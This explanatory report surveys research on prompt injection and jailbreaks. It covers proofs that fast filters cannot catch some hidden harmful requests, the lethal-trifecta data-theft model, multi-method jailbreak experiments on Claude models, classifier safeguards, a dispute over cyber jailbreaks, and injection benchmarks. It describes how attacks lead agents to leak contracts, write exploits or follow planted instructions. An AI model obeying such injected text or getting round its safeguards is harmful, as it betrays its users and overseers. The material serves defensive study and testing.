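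In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that some models make safety mistakes that no fast filter can catch. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic messages that are quick to write but need a long computation to open. They hide a harmful request in such a puzzle, and hide the puzzle in the word choice of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough computing time to open the puzzle, but a filter that runs much faster than the model does not, and cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one.

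The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist and that the filter has no access to the model's weights. It also uses a specially built model, so it does not show that any commercial model has this weakness. Further theorems cover models that share a secret with the attacker, where even much slower filters fail. A backdoored model comes closest to this situation, since whoever planted the trigger has information that the filter lacks. Ball and colleagues also prove a result about output filters, which holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model, but only for a specially constructed definition of harm. Their results do not rule out building safety into the model itself. Nor do they rule out a prompt filter with about as much computing power as the model, which is close to the parity that Wei and colleagues asked for, though that filter would itself have to be made safe.

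Some defences rewrite suspicious prompts instead of rejecting them. An ideal rewriter would leave safe prompts unchanged, turn similar prompts into similar prompts and make every response safe. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove that no rewriter can do all three, and they checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. Suppose every prompt has a harm score and counts as safe if it scores below 0.5, and a series of safe prompts gets closer and closer to a prompt that scores exactly 0.5. The rewriter leaves every prompt in the series unchanged. Because it turns similar prompts into similar prompts, it must also leave the prompt that scores 0.5 unchanged, even though that prompt is not safe.

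This result is narrower than it might seem. The proof assumes a space of prompts without gaps, but real prompts consist of separate tokens. For a finite set of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues prove only that a complete rewriter must turn two different prompts into the same one, which is desirable when one of them is an attack. The main theorem does not cover classifiers that reject prompts outright, safety training, output filters or human review. The failure is also harmless if borderline answers are harmless. In a simulation based on scores from GPT-3.5 Turbo, 66 of 82 groups of prompts were unsafe, and rewriters that could make large enough changes left none of them unsafe.

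Pant and colleagues make the broadest claim about the model itself. They want decisions such as refusing a request or calling a tool to depend only on what untrusted text means, and never on how the attacker spells or encodes it. Their proof begins with the problem of telling trusted text from untrusted text by the model's internal representations. If the two are equally common, even the best possible classifier has an error rate of

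½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of representation are distributed identically and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, for example, the classifier would be wrong 5% of the time. The proof then notes that untrusted text affects the model's decisions through attention, and that training can cover only finitely many of the endless ways to write the same thing. Pant and colleagues conclude that nothing inside such a model can guarantee the property.

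The conclusion holds for guarantees, but a model without a guarantee may still behave correctly. In the trial accompanying the proof, two small models refused the harmful request under all five attack techniques. The property also differs somewhat from resistance to injection, because a model that obeyed every injected command, however it was encoded, would satisfy it. Pant and colleagues exempt models that process trusted and untrusted text separately, and systems in which software outside the model authorises tool calls. The office assistant could therefore still have a guarantee about which addresses it writes to, if ordinary code enforces the rule.

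Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that even a perfect separation of instructions from data would leave a further problem. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The email contains a claim rather than a hidden command. If the agent accepts such claims, attackers can get refunds by lying, and if it rejects them, it will block refunds that the head of department did approve. They argue informally that an agent following any fixed rule will make one of these mistakes, because it lacks the evidence to tell true claims from false ones.

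A human clerk who could not check the claim would be in the same position, so the argument is about missing evidence. It does not rule out verification, since an agent that could look up the approval in the firm's own records would not have to guess. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested two injection classifiers on pairs of emails that differed in a single clause. In each pair, one email claimed an authority that the user had not granted. The classifiers did about as well as chance, which is unsurprising because they were given only the email and not what the user had authorised, but many commercial filters have the same restriction. The argument is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that, in tasks where an agent must act on what it reads, defences had difficulty being trustworthy, useful and fast at the same time.

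### The confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

Access controls can still have these difficulties, even though they do not depend on the model's judgement, because they usually check whose account is making a request and not whose idea it was.

Suppose the supplier's email contains instructions for the office assistant to find a confidential contract and send it to an outside address. The employee has signed in, and the assistant acts with the employee's rights. The assistant requests the contract from the document store, which confirms that the employee may read it. The assistant then tries to send a message with the contract attached, and the mail server confirms that the employee may send email. Every check works as its designers intended, yet the contract leaves the firm, and the log shows an employee sending a document.

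A conventional program can avoid becoming a confused deputy by keeping track of who made each request and using only that person's rights. A model cannot do this reliably, because it merges everyone's text into one calculation. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". He recommends that designers reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. After reading the supplier's email, the office assistant would have only the supplier's rights and could not open the contract. It also could not look up the invoice in the firm's records, so the developer would have to divide the task or involve the employee. Several designs restrict agents in similar ways, which makes the agents somewhat less useful.

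Controls designed for people can help an attacker. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security and an OWASP contributor. Fogel said that in some attacks, lists of approved commands made the attacker's work easier because the commands the agent needed were already on the list. In others, the agent's output changed the limits of the sandbox meant to contain it.

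In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) argues that an agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. The office assistant meets all three conditions, since it can search the firm's documents, reads email from strangers and can write to anyone. None of these abilities is a fault in itself, and together they are most of the reason for having such an assistant. Removing any one of them stops this kind of theft.

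The route for sending data out is often the easiest condition to remove. Willison notes that vendors usually fixed reported leaks by closing that route, which left the injection itself unsolved. The route is also easy to overlook, as with the image link in OWASP's example. Users who connect tools from several makers may create the full combination of conditions without noticing, and no single vendor can prevent it.

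The trifecta, however, describes only data theft. An agent that reads a stranger's email and can delete files could do serious damage without sending anything out. Fogel said that researchers had already shown attacks that need only two of the three conditions. Such attacks also limit what Meta's "rule of two" can prevent, since it allows an agent up to two of the conditions in any session that does not require human approval. Fogel considers both ideas useful for reducing damage but not complete defences.

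### General impossibility and particular gains

In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security specialist Schneier (2026) writes that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases". On the benchmark he cites, the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios.

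The two halves of Schneier's statement are compatible. A proof that some attack must exist, or that nobody can rule one out, does not show how hard the attack is to find, which is roughly what a benchmark measures. Wolf and colleagues' formula even implies that a better-aligned model takes a longer prompt to corrupt, other things being equal.

The first half is more questionable. A reader commenting on the post objects that the paper Schneier links to is about jailbreaks, and that a different architecture might separate trusted tokens from untrusted ones. The exemptions in Pant and colleagues' proof support this objection. "Impossible in general" fairly describes guarantees that rest on a present-day model alone, but it is too strong for every possible system built around one.

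How much these gains matter depends on the attacker and on what the agent can do. Willison considers a product that stops 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security, since there are endless ways to rephrase a malicious instruction. Single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If that rate held for real email, an attacker who wrote to 10,000 assistants could expect about 20 successes. A firm might reasonably accept that risk for an assistant that can only add calendar entries, but not for one that can send out every contract the firm has.

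## Experiments on jailbreaks and the classifiers that block them

### How a jailbreak experiment works

A jailbreak experiment needs a set of forbidden requests, a method of attack and a judge of the answers. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used this design to test three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1. Franco describes the design in enough detail to show how much each choice affects the result.

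The set contains 7,826 requests, which Franco calls "harmful intents". They are divided into ten categories and 55 subcategories, and the categories include fraud, cybersecurity and child safety. The largest subcategory has 599 requests and the smallest has 28, so the larger ones count more in an average over all requests.

A different set of test requests can give a very different success rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that about 3% of single harmful requests sent through the programming interface (API) led to an answer that helped with the harm. In Franco's test, persuasive rewordings of harmful requests succeeded against the same model 0.42% of the time. Persuasive rewording presumably doesn't make a model safer, so the difference probably comes from the requests, the judges or the settings.

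Franco used four families of attack. In tree search (TAP), an attacking model writes several versions of a prompt, drops those that get weak replies and develops the rest. In iterative rewriting (PAIR), the attacking model revises the prompt after each refusal, for up to 12 rounds in eight parallel streams. One-shot persuasion (PAP) rewords the request once, for instance by appealing to authority, without using the target's replies. H4RM3L applies six fixed disguises, such as an encoding or a role-play template. The attacking models were open-weight models without refusals, because refusals to write prompts would have distorted the results.

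The success rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. Franco counts a whole tree search on one request as a single attempt, even if it sends many prompts, but counts each fixed disguise separately. The disguises succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 80 of 46,956 attempts, or 0.17%. Those attempts covered the same 7,826 requests six times, so the disguises may have worked on as many as 1% of the requests, still far below the tree search's 8.5%.

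A scoring model flagged promising answers during the attack, and a panel of five models from five developers then reviewed them. Franco counted a success only if at least four of the five rated the answer harmful. The panel rejected about 84% of the flagged answers from iterative rewriting against Opus 4.8, so relying on the scoring model alone would have produced a much higher success rate.

Gemini 3.8 Flash rated only 20% of the flagged answers harmful, while the other four judges on the panel rated between 58% and 67% harmful. For tree search and persuasion together, the success rate against Opus 4.8 is 10.4% if one vote is enough, 5.8% with four votes and 1.4% if the panel must be unanimous. The number of votes required also affects the ranking of the models. Opus 4.8 does worst if one or two votes are enough, but Fable 5.1 does worst under every stricter rule. Fable 5 does best under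 every rule.

Franco read some of the unanimous cases against Fable 5.1 by hand. About a fifth of the answers opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the requested material, for example as a list of tactics to watch out for. A judge that read only the opening would have scored them as refusals. Nobody has checked the main results by hand on a large scale, and the panel was never given the harmful answers that the first scorer missed.

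### What the three Claude models resisted

The table gives the share of attempts that at least four judges confirmed.

| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative rewriting (PAIR) | 7.66% (38 of 55 subcategories) | 4.70% (27 of 55 subcategories) | Not run |
| One-shot persuasion (PAP) | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises (H4RM3L) | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
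| Tree search and persuasion together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The fixed disguises almost never worked, although encodings had been among the most effective attacks on GPT-4 in 2023. Safety training apparently now covers the well-known disguises. The attacks that still work give the model a plausible reason to answer, and they tend to work early. Just over half of the successful tree searches against each Fable model succeeded at the first step, so persistence explains only part of their advantage.

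A software fault stopped the iterative rewriting campaign against Fable 5 about halfway through the subcategories. The 177 successes recorded are a lower bound on the full count. Franco calls the 4.70% success rate a lower bound too, but the missing subcategories could have lowered it as well as raised it. Franco abandoned the same campaign against Fable 5.1 because of its cost, so all three models can be compared only on tree search and persuasion.

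On those two families, the newest model did worst. The change is largest for persuasion, which succeeded 18 times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. But Franco also used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1. Franco argues that a better attacker should have helped about equally in every family, which did not happen. This argument is not very strong, because persuasion gets only one try and may depend more on how well the attacker writes. The newer attacker is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but how much of it comes from the change in Fable will be uncertain until someone repeats the Fable 5 test with that attacker.

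Some of the differences come from how often each model replied. Opus 4.8 returned some text in 91% of attempts, Fable 5.1 in 76% and Fable 5 in 56%. Among the attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under tree search comes mostly from its higher refusal rate. But an attacker who receives an empty reply has still failed, so the rates in the table are the better measure of protection.

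The models also failed on different subjects. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded for 26.7% of requests about phishing and ransomware and 21.9% of those about developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), while both Fable models were at or near zero on these. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, with a success rate of 45.6%, and Fable 5 on misinformation, with 21.7%. A firm that chooses a model by its overall rate could therefore pick the wrong one for its purpose. Some weaknesses shrank between versions, including child safety, where the success rate under tree search fell from 18.6% for Opus 4.8 to 10.2% for Fable 5 and 5.5% for Fable 5.1.

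The attacks produced 1,315 confirmed harmful answers from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1, with no human expert guiding them. Franco argues that even a low success rate matters at scale, because millions of interactions a day would turn it into a steady stream of harmful output. But these rates apply to attacks, and most users do not attack the model. If 1,000 people each ran a tree search against Opus 4.8 for one forbidden purpose, and their purposes resembled the test set, about 85 would succeed. The resulting harm would depend on what the answers added to material those people could find elsewhere, which the judges did not assess.

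### How classifiers surround a model

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers filter the main model's inputs and outputs, and the output classifier can stop an answer partway through. They are named after a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses the list to generate many examples of both kinds, including disguised ones, and the classifiers learn from these examples. When a new danger appears, the developer can extend the list and retrain the classifiers.

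Testers of these classifiers usually look for universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that unlock most or all of the forbidden requests in an area. A narrow jailbreak unlocks only a specific task. Franco's attacker started afresh on each request, so the study measured narrow success. A model can fail hundreds of times in a test like Franco's and still have no known universal jailbreak. Someone planning a serious attack usually needs help with several steps, and without a universal jailbreak would have to find a new narrow one for each.

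Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attempts to find a universal jailbreak. According to NeuronFeed, a news site, 183 people took part, and none got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. An updated version raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by only 0.38 percentage points and the computing cost by 23.7%. However, Anthropic tested the update's robustness on synthetic attacks, a weaker test than people who adapt to the defence.

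*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that uses an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the conversation. This helps when an answer is full of harmless-looking code words, because its meaning may be clear only beside the prompt that defined them. Running such a classifier on all traffic would take a lot of compute, so a lightweight probe of the main model's internal activity screens everything and passes on only the suspicious exchanges. United Nations University reports that about 5.5% of exchanges are passed on, and that the final decision gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the larger classifier.

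Ball and colleagues' proof about fast filters does not apply directly to a probe, because the probe reads the results of the model's own computation. A probe can still make mistakes.

Anthropic reports that the new system adds about 1% to the computation required. It refused 0.05% of real traffic. This figure is not quite comparable to the earlier 0.38%, which was an increase over an unprotected model, although some summaries compare the two. Testers spent 1,736 hours attacking the system and made about 198,000 attempts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. Some answers may still have been harmful, since an attack that got such answers to seven of the eight questions would be consistent with this result.

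### Tests of Fable 5's safeguards

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with a similar classifier system for cybersecurity. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricted to vetted partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The classifiers are therefore the main safeguard keeping those skills from the public. Anthropic trained them on forbidden exchanges, imitations of likely jailbreaks and attacks that other models generated, with an emphasis on long tasks in which an agent uses tools. When the classifiers detect a forbidden request in one of Anthropic's apps, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead.

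Anthropic wrote in the system card that it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran the most informative outside test. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get an agent to carry out several malicious steps in a row, but could not reliably get it to complete a long task. AISI called the results interim and warned against comparing Fable 5 with other models by how long the jailbreaks took.

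A public contest attracted about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took 1,000 hours of work. Participants found no universal jailbreak and two narrow ones, both for simpler tasks that also have legitimate uses. They attacked Opus 4.8, which had safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, and they could neither automate their attacks through the API nor rewind a conversation after a block. A smaller private contest on Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded.

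Anthropic's own automated attacker, which did not have those handicaps, was a version of Opus 4.7 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. It could run for up to 400 turns, go back after a block and split a task into harmless-looking parts. It completed 73% of a set of short cyber tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. This is the clearest evidence that the new safeguards made a difference, because the same attacker faced all three models, though Anthropic designed the tasks, the attacker and the defence.

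Another tester, Trajectory Labs, found a strategy that got Opus 4.8, with safeguards much like Fable 5's, to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. Trajectory Labs had developed the strategy against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. An unnamed partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5, and none worked on single cyber requests. AISI's success within hours suggests that a model's resistance to known jailbreaks is little evidence that it can resist an expert who can invent a new one.

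The safeguards also affect legitimate users. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects through the API and 0.49% in the Claude app. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, estimates that the safeguards interrupt about 5% of ordinary queries. The tests may not count a request as refused if Opus 4.8 answers it instead, which could explain part of the difference. Mowshowitz considers the interruptions acceptable because most people's realistic alternative was to use Opus 4.8 for everything.

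### The dispute of June 2026

Within days of Fable 5's release, the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed its safeguards by using several agents together, and published what he said was its system prompt. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that the alleged output concerned cybersecurity and chemistry. Anthropic replied that the examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards, but Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction had been bypassed.

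Amazon researchers reported a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and in one case the model also wrote code to exploit the flaw. On June 12, after learning of the report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and access returned the next day.

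Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the Amazon technique was minor. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model that Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Anthropic adds that researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong.

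Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin", so that a dangerous request has to look very innocent to get through. A technique that gets a request inside this margin through defeats the guardrail, as Schneier said, but may give an attacker nothing new. The performance of other models supports Anthropic on whether the attacker gains anything new, but has no bearing on whether the guardrail was defeated.

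Anthropic wrote that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far were minor. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's findings, which included answers about exploitation and several malicious steps in a row. Under Anthropic's own rules, exploit development is outside the safety margin. AISI did not report how useful the answers would have been, so they may have added little to what attackers already had, but calling the jailbreaks minor seems premature.

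### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

After the dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it is developing with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the scores:

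- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- How many different targets or tasks does it work on?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find out about it?

If a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, assessors rate it CJS-0 without considering the other questions. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would probably be rated CJS-0. Assessors can raise the final level, for instance if no quick fix exists, but they cannot lower it.

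Because severity is measured against existing tools, the same jailbreak's severity can change over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before anyone else could would have been severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero. This scoring is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond, but a low score could hide a weak guardrail. A jailbreak that gets a model to find only known flaws today might get a more capable model to find unknown ones.

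The scale covers only cybersecurity, so it does not apply to most of Franco's results, such as the answers about psychological manipulation. Scores also depend on who assigns them. A developer grading jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in a low score, and outsiders often cannot check how the model compares with every other tool.

Anthropic has since used severity levels to describe jailbreaks in its system cards. It reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, whose classifiers interrupt fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, also reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak and describes the model's cyber safeguards as about as robust as Fable 5.1's. Neither report rules out less severe jailbreaks. Opus 5.5 also has a temporarily wider safety margin while Anthropic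 works to reduce false alarms.

The Opus 5.5 card reports that, in tests as an agent without the extra production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It also helped most readily with legitimate security work, but its lower refusal rate leaves more of the protection to the classifiers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar dependence on safeguards. The two names again refer to one model. The public gets it with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organisations must apply for the less restricted version.

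### Models from other developers

Franco tested only Anthropic's models, so the study cannot show whether OpenAI's or Google's resist jailbreaks better. Jailbreak contests differ too much to provide that comparison. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT 5.5*, for example, that OpenAI invited selected researchers to submit universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, but a fair comparison with Fable 5 would need the same tasks, rules and amount of effort. A shared severity scale would help developers describe individual jailbreaks in the same terms, though it would not measure how hard each one was to find.

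Jailbreak rates matter less for open-weight models, since people can remove the refusals from their own copies. Franco's attacking models had been altered this way, and they wrote prompts against Claude without having to be jailbroken.

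## Benchmarks and contests on prompt injection

Attacks on agents are often easier to score than jailbreaks, but the tests take more work to build. The agent needs mailboxes, files and tools to act on, and the tester has to track both the user's goal and the attacker's.

### How AgentDojo scores both goals

Many researchers use AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces, for this purpose. The agent works in one of four settings: an office with email, a calendar and cloud storage; a bank; a travel booking system; or a Slack team chat. At its release, *AgentDojo* (2024) offered 97 realistic user tasks and 629 security tests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 combinations, presumably because the collection has grown.

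Each security test pairs a user's task with an attacker's. The user might ask the agent to summarize unread emails and forward the summary to the team lead, while the attacker wants it to send calendar entries to an outside server. The environment has marked places for the attacker's text, such as the body of an email or the contents of a file, so the agent reads it alongside ordinary material. When the agent has finished, small programs check the state of the environment, for example whether an email was sent or money was moved. No language model acts as judge, which avoids most of the disagreements between judges that cause problems in jailbreak studies.

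Researchers measure both how often the attacker's goal is achieved and utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes, because an agent that does nothing would be perfectly secure. *StepGuard* (2026), which proposes a guard model that checks each tool call before it runs, reports both measures on AgentDojo. Together, the measures also reveal a case that a user would probably miss, in which the agent completes the summary as asked but also sends the calendar away.

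AgentDojo also tests whether the agent can complete the attacker's task when it is given as an ordinary user request. An agent that can't find the calendar can't leak it, even if it tries to follow the injected instruction. That kind of protection disappears as models become more capable, so a weak model's low attack success rate may be a poor guide to its successor's.

AgentDojo's developers described its attacks as relatively simple and hoped that others would add better ones. They also suggested limiting the length or format of the injected text, since a real attacker may have only a short product review to write in. According to *StepGuard*, the newer benchmark AgentDyn has longer tasks, which require the agent to change its plan along the way and include helpful third-party instructions. A defence that ignores every instruction in retrieved text would look excellent on a test where all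 such instructions are malicious, but it should lose utility on AgentDyn, as it would in the earlier example of the supplier's invoice.

### From public contests to two benchmarks

The security company Gray Swan collects attacks from the public by running contests that offer prize money for making agents misbehave. Without such contests, researchers who write a benchmark have to devise the attacks themselves. Gray Swan's work with the UK AI Security Institute has produced two benchmarks, whose names and numbers are easy to confuse.

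The older benchmark, Agent Red Teaming (ART), grew out of a contest that *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes. In one example, a user persuades a medical assistant over several turns to open another patient's records. This is direct injection because the attacker is the user. The contest therefore covered more than instructions planted by third parties.

The newer benchmark, Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI), covers only planted instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes the contest behind it. After a trial round, whose results the researchers left out, participants spent two weeks attacking 13 models from nine companies across 37 target behaviours. The site hid the models' names and shuffled them for each participant, so that nobody could concentrate on a famous model or one known to be weak. Most models ran without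 extended thinking (a setting in which a model reasons at length before it answers), to be fair to models that lack it. The results are therefore a poor guide to the same models with thinking switched on.

Participants could see how the agent responded to an attack before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. People naturally submit the attacks that seem to have worked, so the success rate will be far higher among submissions than among all attempts.

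For the IPI benchmark, Gray Swan and its partners ran a further contest with 28 new scenarios, in which the attacker tries to cause irreversible harm such as leaking private data, deleting files or sending money. The partners include the US government's CAISI and several model developers. After removing duplicates, they selected 1,130 attacks that worked on many different models, according to Anthropic's system card for Opus 5. Gray Swan keeps repeating the contest. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from Reflection, lists rounds in late 2025 and early 2026 and then in April, June, July and August.

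### Results from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on the ART benchmark, a single strong attack succeeded against the model in 4.7% of cases. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Competitors, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, did worse, with rates as high as 92%.

Later Claude models did so well on ART that the benchmark no longer distinguished between them. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic stopped reporting ART and switched to IPI, which shows differences between models after fewer attempts. Schneier cited IPI for Opus 5, against which 0.2% of single attempts succeeded. The table shows the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds against each model Anthropic compared.

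| Model | Attacker's chance within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The 33.6% for Opus 4.5 and the 2.0% for Opus 5 come from different scenarios and different attacks, so they do not show a 17-fold drop in risk. There is still good evidence of progress within each benchmark. Claude models went from 63% at 100 attempts to near the ceiling on ART, and Opus 5 more than halved its predecessor's rate on IPI.

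The differences among the best models are less certain than their lead over the rest. If each of the 1,130 attacks ran once against Opus 5, its 0.2% rate would mean about two successful attacks, and one or two more could have changed the order of Opus 5 and Mythos 5. GPT-5.6 Sol's single-attempt rate of 3.1% would mean about 35, too large a difference from Opus 5 to be due to chance.

The conditions also differed between companies. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards but tested the others through their public services, which may have had such safeguards. This difference favours Anthropic's competitors, if anyone. Gemini 3.1 Pro was at a disadvantage because the attacks came from a contest in which participants had attacked it, and Anthropic says Gemini's result is not directly comparable.

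Within the GPT-5.6 family, the less capable variants were also easier to attack. This matters because firms often use cheaper models for routine work such as sorting email, where an agent reads a lot of text from strangers. The pattern may be weakening. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, describes an improvement in Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive jobs.

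Opus 5.5 followed Opus 5 in September 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. In the slightly more reserved system card, Opus 5.5 performs "similarly or better" on every reported injection test. Anthropic also warns there that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances, which the announcement's short safety paragraph does not mention.

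Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, probably points to the circumstances. It warns that developers may notice the model following instructions inside text that a user has pasted, and it recommends marking such text. If the employee copies the supplier's email into the chat instead of letting the office assistant fetch it, the email arrives as part of the user's message, with the user's authority, and only its content reveals that a stranger wrote it.

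If this is the weakness Anthropic means, a model could have it and still score better on every benchmark. Anthropic defines prompt injection in the Opus 5 card as a malicious instruction hidden in tool results, and AgentDojo also puts its attacks in material that the agent fetches. A test built on that definition will not detect that a model has become more likely to follow instructions in pasted text. For a firm whose staff paste documents into a chat all day, this could matter more than a further drop in the IPI score.

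### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

For Opus 4.5 on ART, where a single attempt succeeds 4.7% of the time, the earlier formula for k independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives a 99% success rate at 100 attempts, but the reported rate is 63%. In the other published pairs, the reported rates also tend to be lower than the formula gives.

| Model and benchmark | One attempt | Number of attempts | Chance if independent | Reported |
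|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.8, IPI | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, IPI | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The main reason is probably that p is an average over scenarios that range from easy for the attacker to nearly hopeless. Extra attempts soon stop helping in the easy scenarios, where the attacker has already succeeded, and they hardly help in the nearly hopeless ones. Because 1 − (1 − p)^k rises more and more slowly as p grows, its average over unequal values of p is always lower than its value at the average p.

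A deliberately crude model shows how far this goes. Suppose that Opus 4.5 cannot be beaten at all in 37% of the scenarios, and that every attempt in the other 63% has the same chance. To give an overall rate of 4.7%, that chance must be 4.7 / 63, or about 7.5%. The attacker's chance within ten attempts is then

0.63 × (1 − 0.925^10) ≈ 34%

and within 100 attempts it is almost exactly 63%. Both are very close to the reported figures. Real scenarios surely don't fall into two such neat groups, and other mixtures would fit as well, but the calculation shows that differences between scenarios are enough to explain the gap. Attempts can also resemble one another. If a model has learned to recognise one kind of trick, 20 variations on it may all fail for the same reason.

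In one test of Opus 5, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer. It succeeded in 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%), all in a single scenario, where about one attempt in 13 succeeded. If the scenarios had been equally vulnerable, 15 successes would be expected to break about nine of them.

On the crude model, some assistants would resist practically any number of attacks, and the rest would almost certainly fail well before the hundredth. The 63% average therefore does not mean that any given assistant has a 37% chance of resisting 100 attacks. A firm can't learn from the published average which kind of assistant it has, so it would have to test its own setup.

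The relevant success rate also depends on the attacker. Someone who wants a particular firm's contracts has to keep trying against one assistant, so the rate for many attempts applies. Anthropic notes that this attacker usually can't rehearse against the target and risks detection with each failure, but also that a single text on a public web page can reach every agent that reads it. An attacker who doesn't care which agent is compromised needs only one attempt at each, so the single-attempt rate applies, as in the earlier example of 10,000 assistants. Differences in success rate between scenarios don't protect against this attacker, who can exploit whichever agents are vulnerable.

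### Coding, computer use and browsing

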